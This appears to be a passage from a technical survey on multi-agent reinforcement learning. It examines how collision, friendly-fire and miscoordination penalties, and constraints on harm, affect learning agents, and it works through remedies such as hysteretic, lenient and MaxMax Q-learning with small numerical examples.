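A collision often has no single offender, so designers penalize either the agents involved or the whole team. If two of ten robots collide, a team-wide penalty also takes reward from the other eight, regardless of what they just did. The noise this adds averages out over enough episodes, but the agents need more data to learn what they did wrong.

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* uses both team-wide and individual penalties for collisions. Three agents must cover three target landmarks and ignore three decoys. Only a fourth agent sees which are which, and it cannot move but can send the others messages. Agents trained with the standard methods DDPG and MADDPG, which penalized the whole team, collided more than four times as often as agents trained with the paper's own method, which penalized only those involved. The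 paper's agents also covered more than twice as many targets as those trained with MADDPG, so they didn't avoid collisions by standing still.

But the penalty may have had little to do with this. In the paper's method, the fourth agent acts as a manager that gives each worker a target, and each worker earns reward for approaching its target. Workers with different targets have less reason to meet, regardless of which agents are penalized for collisions. The manager receives no penalty when workers collide, even if the targets it assigned made their paths cross, so it has a reason to prevent collisions only if they delay the task.

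Blocked paths in *PRIMAL* pose the incentive problem described earlier. An agent loses 0.3 for each move and 0.5 for each step it stands still away from its goal, but nothing for resting on its goal. When all agents are on their goals at once, the episode ends with a reward of 20, which in theory gives an agent a reason to let others through. But agents trained without further measures still blocked their teammates, even when moving aside would have ended the episode sooner and earned everyone more reward. The researchers briefly tried joint rewards for agents within view of each other, saw no noticeable difference and abandoned the idea.

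The blocking penalty of 2 makes the benefit of moving immediate. If letting a teammate pass takes one move away, one step of waiting and one move back, the agent loses 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is less than it would lose in the first step by staying. Without the blocking penalty, the agent would have to weigh this certain loss against a distant bonus that also depends on everyone else.

An agent can learn from such a penalty only if it can recognize the situation that triggers it. *PRIMAL*'s agents see just a 10 by 10 area around themselves, while the program that detects blocking uses the whole map. The researchers therefore matched the 10-step threshold for blocking to the width of this area, and added a network output trained to predict when the agent is blocking someone. They also trained agents on expert demonstrations and more crowded maps. Leaving out the penalty, the demonstrations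 or the crowded maps made learning unstable or produced a worse policy. So the penalty helped, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have been enough alone.

Later systems in this line kept parts of the scheme. *PRIMAL2* (2020) gives a penalty of 2 for a collision and a reward of 5 for reaching a goal, and *SCRIMP* (2023) keeps the blocking penalty. However, *SCRIMP* reports that negative rewards gave worse solutions than direct supervision for teaching agents not to walk into walls. In direct supervision, the training program labels the bad moves and the network learns to avoid them. This requires knowing in advance which moves are bad, which is easy for a wall but not for a teammate, because whether two agents collide depends on what both choose at the same moment.

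### Paying for a partner's losses

A designer can also penalize an agent for a partner's bad outcome without first deciding who caused it. Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, trained a factory and a retailer in a simulated supply chain, each with its own policy and its own costs for stock and shortages. A shortage of one unit cost the retailer 140 and the factory 70. In a second version of the reward, the factory also paid 20 for each unit the retailer was short, and the retailer paid 10 for each unit the factory was short. The researchers preferred this to sharing profits, which they consider unrealistic between companies.

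Both charges are one seventh of what the shortage costs the partner, so the scheme amounts to additive sharing with ρ = 1/7, applied only to shortages. The researchers also varied the information the factory sent the retailer about its stock: none, true, false or a mixture. The table shows the two agents' combined reward, averaged over ten training runs. It excludes the additional penalties so that the two versions are comparable.

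| Factory's messages | High demand, own costs only | High demand, paying for partner's shortages | Low demand, own costs only | Low demand, paying for partner's shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,323 | 1,262 | −52 | 8 |
| True | 1,317 | 1,195 | −119 | 22 |
| False | 1,335 | 1,312 | −145 | −145 |
| Mixed | 1,311 | 1,288 | −128 | −55 |

Under high demand, the additional penalties made the pair worse off in every case. Wang and colleagues explain that high demand forces both agents to hold large stocks and leaves them little room to change strategy. Under low demand, the penalties helped except when the factory lied.

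Another explanation is that the penalties helped only when the penalized agent could prevent the shortage. Under high demand, the trained factory never ran short, so the retailer was never penalized. The factory was penalized for the retailer's shortages but could hardly influence them. In the model's equations, the retailer's stock grows by whatever it orders and the price is fixed, so the factory can affect the retailer only through its messages. The retailer's average shortages rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.056.

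Under low demand, the factory sometimes ran short, and the retailer could prevent this by ordering less. With the penalty, the retailer's average stock fell from 7.3 units to 4.7, and the factory's average shortages fell from 0.007 to 0.002. The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so the smallest differences, such as 23 out of about 1,300, may be due to chance.

In the bachelor's thesis *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ševčík (2026) tested seven reward schemes, including one that penalizes agents when a teammate dies. Two knights and two archers defend the bottom of the screen against zombies. Some zombies carry shields that only knights can break, so the archers depend on the knights. In the baseline scheme, each agent earns reward only for its own kills and broken shields. In the Survival scheme, each surviving agent also loses 2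 when a teammate dies and earns up to 0.025 per step, in proportion to the share of the team still alive.

Enemies cause the deaths, so this penalty punishes agents for failing to protect a teammate. The first death also lowers each survivor's bonus by 0.00625 per step, which adds up to at most 0.625 over the rest of the game at the thesis's discount factor of 0.99. The penalty is more than three times that. Because Survival always combined the penalty with the bonus, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

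Survival teams lasted longest, averaging 701 steps over five training runs, compared with 556 for the baseline. The knights stayed in front, the archers fired from behind, and the team attacked selectively rather than as often as it could. This caution doesn't look excessive, but the thesis measures success by how long the team lasts, which is close to what Survival rewards. The same caution could be a weakness in a game scored by kills.

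The advantage also depended on the rules and the learning setup. In *Reward Design Selects Coordination Regimes in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, Ševčík reports these average lengths in steps. The Shared Reward scheme puts half of each kill's reward into a pool for all agents that attacked in that step.

| Setup | Survival | Shared Reward | Baseline |
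|---|---|---|---|
| Main setup | 701 | 609 | 556 |
| Archers can also break shields | 573 | 668 | 572 |
| Agents see the whole map | 584 | 666 | 502 |
| A separate network for each agent | 510 | 508 | 510 |
| One network for all agents | 504 | 586 | 379 |

When archers could break shields too, Survival did no better than the baseline. In the main setup, removing one knight from a Survival team shortened the game by 451 steps, while removing an archer shortened it by only 37. The scheme seems to have worked by keeping the knights alive, since a team could hardly continue without them. When the knights became less essential, sharing the rewards of attack worked better than penalizing deaths.

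### Limits in place of fixed penalties

To choose a good penalty, a designer has to know what a friendly hit is worth in units of reward. It can be easier to say how many hits are acceptable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer counts harm separately, as a cost, and trains the agents to earn as much reward as possible while the expected cost per episode, C, stays within a limit d. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training:

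new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The number η sets the size of each adjustment. Between updates, λ works like an ordinary harm penalty.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 friendly hits per episode, η = 5, and λ starts at 1. If the team averages 0.3 hits, λ rises to 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. In the shooting example with g = 1 and individual rewards, an agent that fired when p exceeded 1/2 now fires only when p exceeds 2/3. If the average then drops to 0.06, λ falls to 2 − 5 × 0.04 = 1.8.

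When a shared reward already keeps hits below the limit, λ falls to zero, so this method avoids double counting, while a fixed penalty would still apply. But a limit can be too strict. In the table for the shooting example, the team did best with 56 hits in 1,000 chances. If the designer allows only 20, λ has to reach 4, and the team loses the same 27 as it would with a fixed penalty of 4.

A limit of zero also means that λ can never fall. No policy can have fewer than zero hits, so C − d is never negative, and λ rises after every hit. A few accidents early in training can therefore leave the agents with a permanently high penalty. The analysis in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which covers several limits at once, excludes limits of zero because it assumes that some policy can keep every cost strictly below its limit.

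*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows what a rising multiplier guarantees. In the simple version used here, the average cost over K updates exceeds the limit by at most the total rise in λ divided by ηK. If λ rises from 1 to 3 over 1,000 updates with η = 5, the average excess is at most 2/5,000, or 0.0004 hits per episode. This guarantee covers only the average over all of training. It doesn't limit how many episodes involve too much harm or show that the agents' behavior settles down.

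The guarantee is also of little use if λ keeps growing quickly. The paper constructs a case in which λ grows forever while the policy remains unsafe. The agent relies on a network to predict costs, but the network fails to identify the unsafe action. A larger λ can't help, because it multiplies a prediction that gives the agent no incentive to change.

An average over situations can also hide harm. If a narrow corridor appears in one episode out of ten, a team that hits a teammate every time it enters the corridor, and never anywhere else, meets a limit of 0.1 hits per episode. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this problem for single agents, noting that one overall limit doesn't guarantee safety in any particular state. One remedy is to train a network that gives each state its own multiplier. But the paper points out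 that ordinary multiplier methods already tend to swing between too much and too little caution, and that such a network can make the swings larger.

With several agents, the designer also has to decide who sets the multiplier. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent adjusts its own multiplier from the costs it observes, and the team uses the average when it chooses actions. If one of five agents observes too much harm and raises its multiplier by 1, the average rises by only 0.2, so a problem that only one agent observes has a weak effect on the team. The method also caps the multiplier, which limits how cautious the agents can become. Researchers can change the multiplier without retraining the agents and measure how much reward the team loses for each reduction in harm. A designer could use these measurements to choose the limit on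 harm.

Even with the right multiplier, penalising every agent equally can stop a team from moving. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying one load towards an obstacle. To get around it, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty when the load gets too close, they all learn to change what they are doing, their corrections conflict and the load gets stuck.

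Their method divides the cost among the robots according to their influence on the violation. It measures influence as how much a small change in a robot's action would have affected the violation, including effects later in the episode. If the three robots' influences are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1 and the team's cost rises by 0.3, their individual costs rise by 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15. The average increase is still 0.3, and the multiplier still depends on the team's cost.

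Influence is not the same as fault. The calculation uses only the size of the effect, not its direction, so a robot that pulled the load away from the obstacle can pay as much as one that pushed it closer. The larger charge gives the most influential robot the strongest signal to learn from, and the robot finds out which way to push by comparing the results of different actions. (Other methods divide blame by asking what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.)

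The method also assigns a cost only when a violation is worse than any before it in the episode. If the load enters the forbidden zone by 0.2, then by 0.1 and then by 0.5, the costs are 0.2, 0 and 0.3. This limits how bad the worst violation gets but not how often violations happen. For friendly fire, a designer would usually want to count every hit.

Zheng and colleagues report that, in simulations, their robots delivered the load safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as robots trained with other constrained methods. Safe success in a navigation task improved by 11.1%, and 50 to 68% more vehicles got through in a traffic-control task. In all three tasks, the team meets or breaks a limit together, and agents don't attack teammates. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate how small changes in an action alter the outcome. A shot that either hits or misses doesn't provide this information,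 so a designer would have to replace the hit with a gradual measure, such as how close the shot passes to the teammate.

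## Why penalties can stop agents from coordinating

In the shooting example, the agent knew how likely its teammate was to be clear. A learning agent has to estimate this from experience while its teammate is still exploring, so it may stop choosing an action that would lead to a high reward with a trained teammate. This failure is called relative overgeneralization, and it can occur even when agents share every reward and the best joint action carries no penalty.

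### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier studied this problem in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), using games small enough to check by hand. In each round, two agents simultaneously choose from three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table. In the penalty game, the reward k is zero or negative.

| | Teammate chooses A | Teammate chooses B | Teammate chooses C |
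|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent chooses C | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents do best if both choose A or both choose C. Action B never leads to a penalty, but it earns at most 2. Against a teammate that chooses at random, A and C each earn (10 + k)/3 on average, where k is the penalty, and B earns 2/3. B therefore earns more on average than A or C when k is below −8. At k = −5, A earns 1.7 on average, and at k = −20 it earns −3.3. The penalty lowers the average reward for A with an untrained teammate, but it doesn't change what the agents should do, because two agents that both choose A never receive it.

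While the agents explore, one sometimes chooses A when the other chooses C, and the penalties push both towards B. This preference then sustains itself. Suppose each agent now chooses B except in one round out of ten, when it picks any of the three actions at random. Out of 30 times that an agent tries A, its teammate chooses B 28 times, C once and A once, on average. With k = −25, A earns an average of (10 − 25)/30 = −0.5 and B earns about 1.9, so each agent keeps learning that B is better. Both choose A in only one round out of 900, and even less often as they explore less.

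Once the agents have settled on B, removing the penalty is not enough to make them switch to A. Even at k = 0, A earns an agent more than B only if its teammate, which otherwise chooses B, explores in more than 43% of rounds. At k = −5, the teammate must explore in more than 67% of rounds, and at k = −8 or below, A never earns more than B, however often the teammate explores.

Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of a range of penalties up to 100, and larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach a payoff of 10. These agents could see each other's actions and learned a separate value for every joint action, so they could learn that choosing A together gives a payoff of 10. But they judged each of their own actions by its average value, weighted by how often the teammate had chosen each of its actions, and so did little better than independent learners.

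### The climbing game

The climbing game, from the same paper, has only one best joint action.

| | Teammate chooses A | Teammate chooses B | Teammate chooses C | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Agent chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

Against a random teammate, C has by far the best average reward, although a reward of 11 is available. The teammate's averages for A, B and C are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it also learns to choose C, and both earn 5. While the teammate keeps choosing C, the agent can earn 6 by switching to B. The teammate can then earn 7 by switching to B as well. The agents in Claus and Boutilier's experiment followed this path and stopped at 7. From there, an agent that tries A alone gets −30.

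Moving gradually to the reward of 11 doesn't work either. Suppose the teammate chooses A with probability q and B otherwise. The agent's expected reward is then 41q − 30 for A, 7 − 37q for B and 0 for C. A is its best choice only when q exceeds 73%. Between 19% and 73%, its best choice is C, so a teammate that shifts partway from B to A leads the agent to switch to the safe action rather than to A.

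### Modern learners and the average over teammates

Deep learning did not remove the problem. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine algorithms on both games, with 25 rounds per episode. In the penalty game, perfect coordination earns 250 and always choosing B earns 50. The algorithms earned about 250 at k = 0 but only about 50 at k = −25 and at every larger penalty tested, up to k = −100. They tested no values between 0 and −25, so the results are consistent with the threshold of −8 but don't show exactly where it is. In the climbing game, the algorithms earned between about 170 and 195 out of a possible 275. A pair that gets 7 in every round would earn 175.

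Several of these algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. They make an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it did better than the agent's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. In the penalty game at k = −25, two agents that choose at random earn −3.1 on average. A earns −5 on average and B earns 0.7, so their advantages are −1.9 and 3.8. The first updates therefore move both agents towards B. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* that an action can have a negative advantage because the teammates still act poorly, rather than because the action itself is poor.

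MADDPG's central critic sees every agent's action and can learn the whole payoff table, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) attributes the failure to how MADDPG updates each agent's policy. The update combines that agent's action with teammate actions from stored experience, not with the best ones available. Even if the critic has learned that A with A gives a reward of 10, the update averages that 10 with the results of the teammates' earlier mistakes.

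More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms either fail to stay at the best joint action or get stuck on safer ones.

Negative rewards make this failure more likely, but it can happen without them. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) describes a game where each agent has three actions. The best joint action earns a reward of 10, others earn 5, 6 or 7, and the rest earn nothing. With a teammate that acts randomly, the action that can earn 10 averages only 3.3, while another averages 4.3 because it earns a reward with two of the teammate's three actions. Judging each action by its highest reward instead of its average would identify the right action here, and several remedies build on this idea.

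### Choosing between equally good outcomes

Agents can also fail to coordinate because there are two equally good outcomes. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both choose A or both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If a teammate chooses at random, each action earns 5 on average, so the average doesn't favor a worse action. The agents only need to settle on the same one. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, they did this within about 50 rounds and reached each outcome in about half of the trials.

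In the penalty game, agents face both penalties and a choice between two equally good joint actions. If they learned to disregard the penalties, A and C would look equally good, and one agent might choose A while the other chose C. For that reason, Claus and Boutilier found that agents that judged actions only by their best possible result did badly in this game. The climbing game has a single best joint action, so a tie between equally good choices can't explain why agents miss it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates the two problems by testing agents on a plain coordination game as well as on the climbing and penalty games.

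### Hunting in pairs

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) uses a larger test of the same principle. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and each agent sees only the 5 by 5 area around it. If two agents beside the same prey try to catch it in the same step, the team earns 10, and the prey and both agents leave the grid. The team can therefore catch at most four prey, for a total of 40. If an agent tries to catch prey alone, the team receives a punishment of f.

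VDN, short for value decomposition networks, estimates the team's return by adding up one number per agent, which depends on that agent's own action and observations. DCG, the method the paper introduces, also learns a value for each pair of agents' actions. Without a punishment, the two did equally well. As the punishment grew, VDN's results across eight training runs became less reliable, and at punishments of 1.5 or more it failed completely. At a punishment of 2, VDN, independent Q-learners and QMIX, a more flexible relative of VDN, all ended with a return of zero, while DCG still learned to catch nearly as much prey as possible.

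A return of zero here means that the hunters had become so over-cautious that they stopped trying. They caught nothing and received no punishment.

A rough calculation suggests why a punishment much smaller than the reward of 10 can have this effect. Suppose two hunters stand beside a prey and one tries to catch it with probability q. If the other tries too, the team expects 10q − f(1 − q), and if not, it expects −fq. Trying is better when

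q > f/(10 + 2f),

which is 11.5% for f = 1.5. A hunter beside a prey has at most five available actions, because it can't move into the prey's cell. One that acts at random therefore tries to catch the prey at least one time in five, and at first it is worth joining in.

But the researchers reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. If neither hunter has learned to catch by then, q falls below 11.5% after about 22,000 steps, or some 110 full-length episodes. By step 50,000, q is only about 1%, and even a punishment of 0.1 would keep the hunters from trying. These numbers are approximate because the calculation ignores later rewards and the other six hunters, but the agents do have limited time to discover the joint catch.

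Other results from the experiment fit this account. When the researchers gave DCG values for only some pairs of agents, such as neighbors in a ring, some runs came close to the best possible return and others ended at zero. The researchers suggest, but did not test directly, that in the failed runs the early catches happened between agents without a shared value, and the agents had stopped trying by the time other pairs might have succeeded.

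The problem doesn't arise in every cooperative task. On six StarCraft II battle maps, methods with and without pairwise values performed about equally well, and Böhmer and colleagues conclude that relative overgeneralization probably doesn't occur in this benchmark. A method that wins those battles may still fail in a task that penalizes agents for acting without their teammates.

### Why a sum over agents cannot represent the penalty

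VDN also has difficulty because it adds up one number per agent. Suppose two hunters are beside a prey and the punishment is 2. If one hunter waits, the other lowers the team's reward by 2, from 0 to −2, by switching from waiting to catching. If the first hunter tries to catch, the same switch raises the reward by 12, from −2 to 10. A sum can't represent both changes, because the switch has to change the total by the same amount in each case.

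A sum can at best average these changes, weighted by how often each case occurs. If each hunter tries to catch 10% of the time, the average is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 12 = −0.6, so catching looks worse than waiting. The table shows the sum that fits the rewards most closely, with squared errors weighted in the same way.

| What the hunters do | How often | Actual reward | Estimate from the best sum |
|---|---|---|---|
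| Both try to catch | 1% | 10 | −1.34 |
| One tries, one waits | 18% | −2 | −0.74 |
| Both wait | 81% | 0 | −0.14 |

The joint catch is the best outcome but gets the lowest estimate. More training wouldn't correct this, because the sum already fits the data as well as any sum can. The estimate depends heavily on how the agents act while they learn. If each hunter tried to catch half the time, the average change would be +5 and the sum would be higher for catching.

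A sum can still lead to the right behavior. Both hunters will catch if the numbers are higher for catching than for waiting, as Böhmer and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. But training fits the numbers to the rewards, and when joint catches are rare, the closest fit gives waiting the higher number.

QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function, but this function must be monotonic, meaning that the team's estimated value cannot fall when one agent's own value rises. Each agent's ranking of its actions must therefore be the same whatever its teammates do. A monotonic function can represent a game that gives a reward of 10 for a joint catch and 0 otherwise, because trying to catch never lowers the reward. If a lone attempt is penalized, trying to catch is better than waiting when the teammate also tries and worse when it doesn't, and no monotonic function can represent both cases.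 If the penalty is small, the joint catch may still have the highest estimate.

*Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) derives a general formula for the value estimates agents learn when each estimate is a sum of one term per agent. For two agents, the estimate for a joint action is the average reward of one agent's action, plus the average reward of the other's, minus the overall average. These averages depend on which actions the agents currently prefer, so learning can have more than one stable end point. In the penalty game with k = −25 and 10% exploration, agents that already favor A earn 8.5 on average with A and almost nothing with B, so they stay at A. Agents that favor B stay at B, as shown above.

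Wan and colleagues give the same formula for monotonic functions, but that formula can't be right for every game. In the game with a reward of 10 for a joint catch and no punishment, a monotonic function can match the rewards exactly, while a sum can't.

A richer value function removes this limit. QTRAN, which learns a value for the actions of all agents together, also learned the hunting task at a punishment of 2, but it needed more experience than DCG because there are so many joint actions. Its hunters choose their actions separately, so DCG's success doesn't depend only on its agents exchanging messages while choosing.

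### From failed coordination to real harm

These games use miscoordination penalties, which apply when agents' choices don't fit together. A harm penalty can have the same effect, because firing past a teammate, like trying to catch the prey, is safe only if the teammate cooperates. In the corridor example, a wandering teammate is in the line of fire half the time, while one that keeps clear is there only one time in twenty. Suppose keeping clear subtracts 0.1 from the team's reward, a shot that reaches the enemy adds 1, a friendly hit subtracts 2, and both agents receive the team's total.

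| | Teammate keeps clear | Teammate wanders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fires | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Agent holds its fire | −0.1 | 0 |

If the teammate chooses at random whether to keep clear, firing earns 0.125 on average and holding fire earns −0.05, so the agent learns to fire. If the penalty for a hit is 4 instead of 2, firing earns −0.425 on average, so the agent learns to hold fire. But firing while the teammate keeps clear would still earn the team 0.65, more than any other combination.

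The two agents can still find this combination. The teammate has a reason to keep clear if the agent fires in more than about 4% of its chances, and the agent has a reason to fire if the teammate keeps clear more than two thirds of the time. The result depends on which of them learns faster. Wei and Luke note that relative overgeneralization requires at least three actions per agent. With only two, a random teammate can make the best joint action look bad to one agent but not to both. Agents in most simulated battles have many more actions, so the best joint action can look bad to both.

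If rewards are individual and only the shooter is penalized for a hit, the teammate loses nothing by wandering, whereas keeping clear would reduce its reward by 0.1. The shooter then has to learn alone, and with a penalty of 4 it learns not to shoot. Penalizing the teammate as well, as in the air-combat experiment, would give it a reason to keep clear.

The comparison is limited because a harm penalty may stand for real damage. In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents have to push a boulder together and lose reward if one tries alone. Nothing breaks when they fail, so a designer who only wants them to move the boulder could lower the penalty during training. A friendly hit in simulation is equally harmless, so it can make sense to train agents with a modified reward first and then on the original task, as *CURO* (Shi and Liu,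 2022) does. With physical robots, however, every hit during training does harm.

An agent is sometimes right to hold fire. If its teammate can't see it or has no room to move, the teammate will keep wandering into the line of fire however long it trains. With a penalty of 4 per hit, each shot then lowers the team's reward by 1.5 on average. To distinguish this case from relative overgeneralization, a designer can keep the full harm penalty and train the agent beside a teammate that already stays out of the line of fire. If the agent now fires and the team's reward rises, it had been holding fire because its earlier teammate was inexperienced.

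Some risk can remain even when a teammate is well trained. Two hunters that always try to catch together never receive the punishment, but in the shooting example, one shot in twenty hits a teammate even when that teammate keeps clear. An agent that judged firing only by its best result would value every shot at 1 and ignore those hits.

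## Learning methods that keep agents coordinating under penalties

An agent that averages over everything its teammates do undervalues actions that work only with a trained teammate, a problem called relative overgeneralization. An agent that considers only the best result of each action ignores the risk of bad ones. Most remedies fall between these extremes and change how an agent learns from bad results, how it represents and explores joint actions, or which reward it trains on first.

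### Smaller steps after bad results

In ordinary Q-learning, an agent moves its estimate Q by a fraction α of the difference δ between the latest result and the estimate. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a smaller fraction β when the result is disappointing:

new Q = Q + αδ if δ ≥ 0

new Q = Q + βδ if δ < 0, with β < α

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces the Apprentice Firemen Game, a longer version of the climbing game. Each agent picks a tool, and one agent's explosive can injure a teammate that holds an extinguisher. When both agents reach the fire, they receive the reward that the payoff table lists for their tools.

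| | Teammate has explosive | Teammate has extinguisher | Teammate has blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has explosive | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent has extinguisher | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Agent has blanket | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the teammate picks at random, the blanket has the best average for both agents (0.13 for the agent and 0.3 for its teammate), and the explosive averages −0.07.

Suppose an agent's estimate for the explosive is 0.2, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.02. A reward of 0.8 raises the estimate to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. If the reward is −1 instead, an ordinary learner would lower the estimate from 0.2 to 0.08, but a hysteretic learner lowers it only to 0.2 − 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.176.

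Over many rounds, the estimate settles where the upward and downward steps balance. With a random teammate, this happens when

α(0.8 − Q) = β[(Q + 1) + Q],

so for β/α = 0.2 the explosive is worth 0.43. The same calculation gives no other tool more than about 0.41 for either agent, so both learn to pick the explosive. If β/α is above about 0.21, at least one of them still prefers something safer.

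### Forgiving early mistakes

Lenient learning ignores some bad results completely. It does so with probability

l = 1 − e^(−KT),

where K is a constant and T is a "temperature" that the agent stores for each pair of observation and action. T falls each time the agent meets that pair again. With K = 2, the agent ignores 86% of bad results at T = 1 but only 18% at T = 0.1. Ignoring 86% of them has the same average effect as taking 14% of a full step after each one. A lenient learner therefore behaves much like a hysteretic one whose ratio β/α starts at 0.14 and rises towards 1.

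The rising ratio matters when rewards are random. In a second version of the game, two extinguishers earn 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Their average is still 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 that two explosives earn. But if a hysteretic learner's teammate also has an extinguisher, the learner's estimate Q for the extinguisher settles where 0.6α(1 − Q) = 0.4βQ. At β/α = 0.2, Q is about 0.88, so extinguishers look better than explosives. Ranking the two pairs correctly requires a ratio above 0.375, but discounting the effect of a teammate's random choices requires one below about 0.21, so no fixed ratio does both.

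A lenient learner can pass through both ranges, but it has to cool at the right time. If it cools while the teammate still picks tools at random, it goes back to averaging and prefers the blanket. If it cools too late, both agents may have settled on extinguishers, and an agent that switches to the explosive alone gets −1.

### The firemen in training

The researchers tested deep-network versions of both methods. In a small layout, the two agents picked their equipment in the same area and took on the color of their tools, so each could see the other's choice. With fixed rewards, lenient agents and hysteretic agents with β/α = 0.4 both learned to use explosives. That ratio is above the 0.21 calculated for a random teammate, probably because real teammates don't act randomly for long. When choosing two extinguishers gave a random reward, only the lenient agents consistently ended up choosing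 explosives, after favoring extinguishers at first.

They could make this switch because an agent could respond to a choice it saw its partner make. In some trained pairs, one agent followed the other, waiting for it to pick first. Paired with unfamiliar leaders, half of the followers that had learned to use extinguishers took an explosive when the leader did.

Lenient agents also needed more time when the fire had more access points, because each one added temperatures that had to fall. With enough access points, the agents had still not settled completely on explosives after 10,000 episodes.

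In a larger layout, the agents could no longer watch each other. They started at separate fire stations, picked a tool they could not exchange, and then crossed a street grid where wandering civilians blocked the roads. Hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.5 still learned to use explosives when rewards were fixed, but not when rewards were random. The researchers found no setting with which lenient agents succeeded reliably. The reward came long after the choice of tool, and delays made the estimates for all three tools fluctuate. Once a lenient agent's temperature had dropped enough to average out this noise, the agent was also averaging in its teammate's mistakes.

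### Discarding failed episodes

The paper's own method, negative update intervals, leaves an episode out of training if its result is too poor for the tool the agent used. For each tool, the agent keeps a lower bound that starts at the best reward it has ever received with that tool. The bound then falls gradually, but only after episodes that come close to the best reward, so it stays put while the teammate is exploring other tools. The agent trains on an episode only if

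reward ≥ max(lower bound, m − s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its recent rewards with that tool. If an explosive injures the teammate early in training, the −1 falls below the bound, and the estimate for the explosive doesn't change.

In 30 runs of 10,000 episodes on the larger layout, explosives became the most common choice with both fixed and random rewards, whether or not civilians blocked the roads. With random rewards, the agents again overvalued extinguishers at first and then corrected themselves. Four agents with two fires to put out also came to favor explosives. A couple of runs faltered in the hardest version, where all nine combinations of tools gave random rewards.

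The method needs a list of possible strategies, written by a person in advance, and a program that recognizes which one an agent followed. An agent using it can also mistake bad luck for a teammate's error. Suppose a strategy has only two possible results, a distance D apart, and the worse one occurs with probability q. The mean is (1 − q)D above the worse result, and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)) × D. Whenever q is below 1/2, the worse result is more than one standard deviation below the mean, so the agent discards it.

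Under this rule, two agents that always used extinguishers would discard every 0 and keep valuing the pair at 1. But if 3% of recent extinguisher episodes end in −1, the standard deviation grows enough that the agents stop discarding the zeros, which may be how the trained agents corrected themselves.

### Estimating what a good teammate would do

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has each agent predict the next state that would result if its teammate coordinated well. In the paper's example, two agents earn 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise, so A earns less on average than the other actions when the teammate explores at random.

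MaxMax Q-learning trains two networks to estimate the range of states that could follow an agent's action. The agent samples several states from this range, adds the reward for reaching each state to the discounted value of the best action there, and moves its estimate of the original action's value towards the highest total. In the example, the possible totals after choosing A are 3 and −6, so the agent learns from the 3 however rarely its teammate cooperates. The best total for the other actions is 0.

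Each agent needs only its own experience to learn, which suits drones that can't reliably send data to a central computer. Zhu and colleagues report that the method often matched or beat earlier ones and often learned from less experience. But they derive it for deterministic environments, where an agent's choice in a given state can lead to different states only if its teammates act differently. If chance also affects the outcome, the highest total reward may come from luck that the teammates can't reproduce.

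### Value functions and exploration

A method that trains agents centrally can represent the penalty directly. Deep coordination graphs do this by assigning a joint value to pairs of agents. Hunters trained with them still caught prey at a penalty where hunters trained with VDN or QMIX caught none.

Another option is to keep the simple value function but weight some errors more than others when fitting it. Zhu and colleagues list such weighting schemes among the remedies for QMIX. In the earlier hunting example, each hunter tried to catch 10% of the time, and the best-fitting sum gave the joint catch the lowest value. Suppose training now gives one tenth of the usual weight to results worse than the current estimate.

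| What the hunters do | Actual reward | Best sum, equal weights | Best sum, low weight on worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both try to catch | 10 | −1.34 | 5.67 |
| One tries, one waits | −2 | −0.74 | 2.81 |
| Both wait | 0 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

Catching now looks better than waiting, so both hunters try. The sum still can't represent the punishment, and its estimate for a lone attempt is now 2.81, when the real reward is −2. This error does no harm while the hunters act together, but a hunter whose partner is out of reach can't tell from the estimate that trying alone will be punished.

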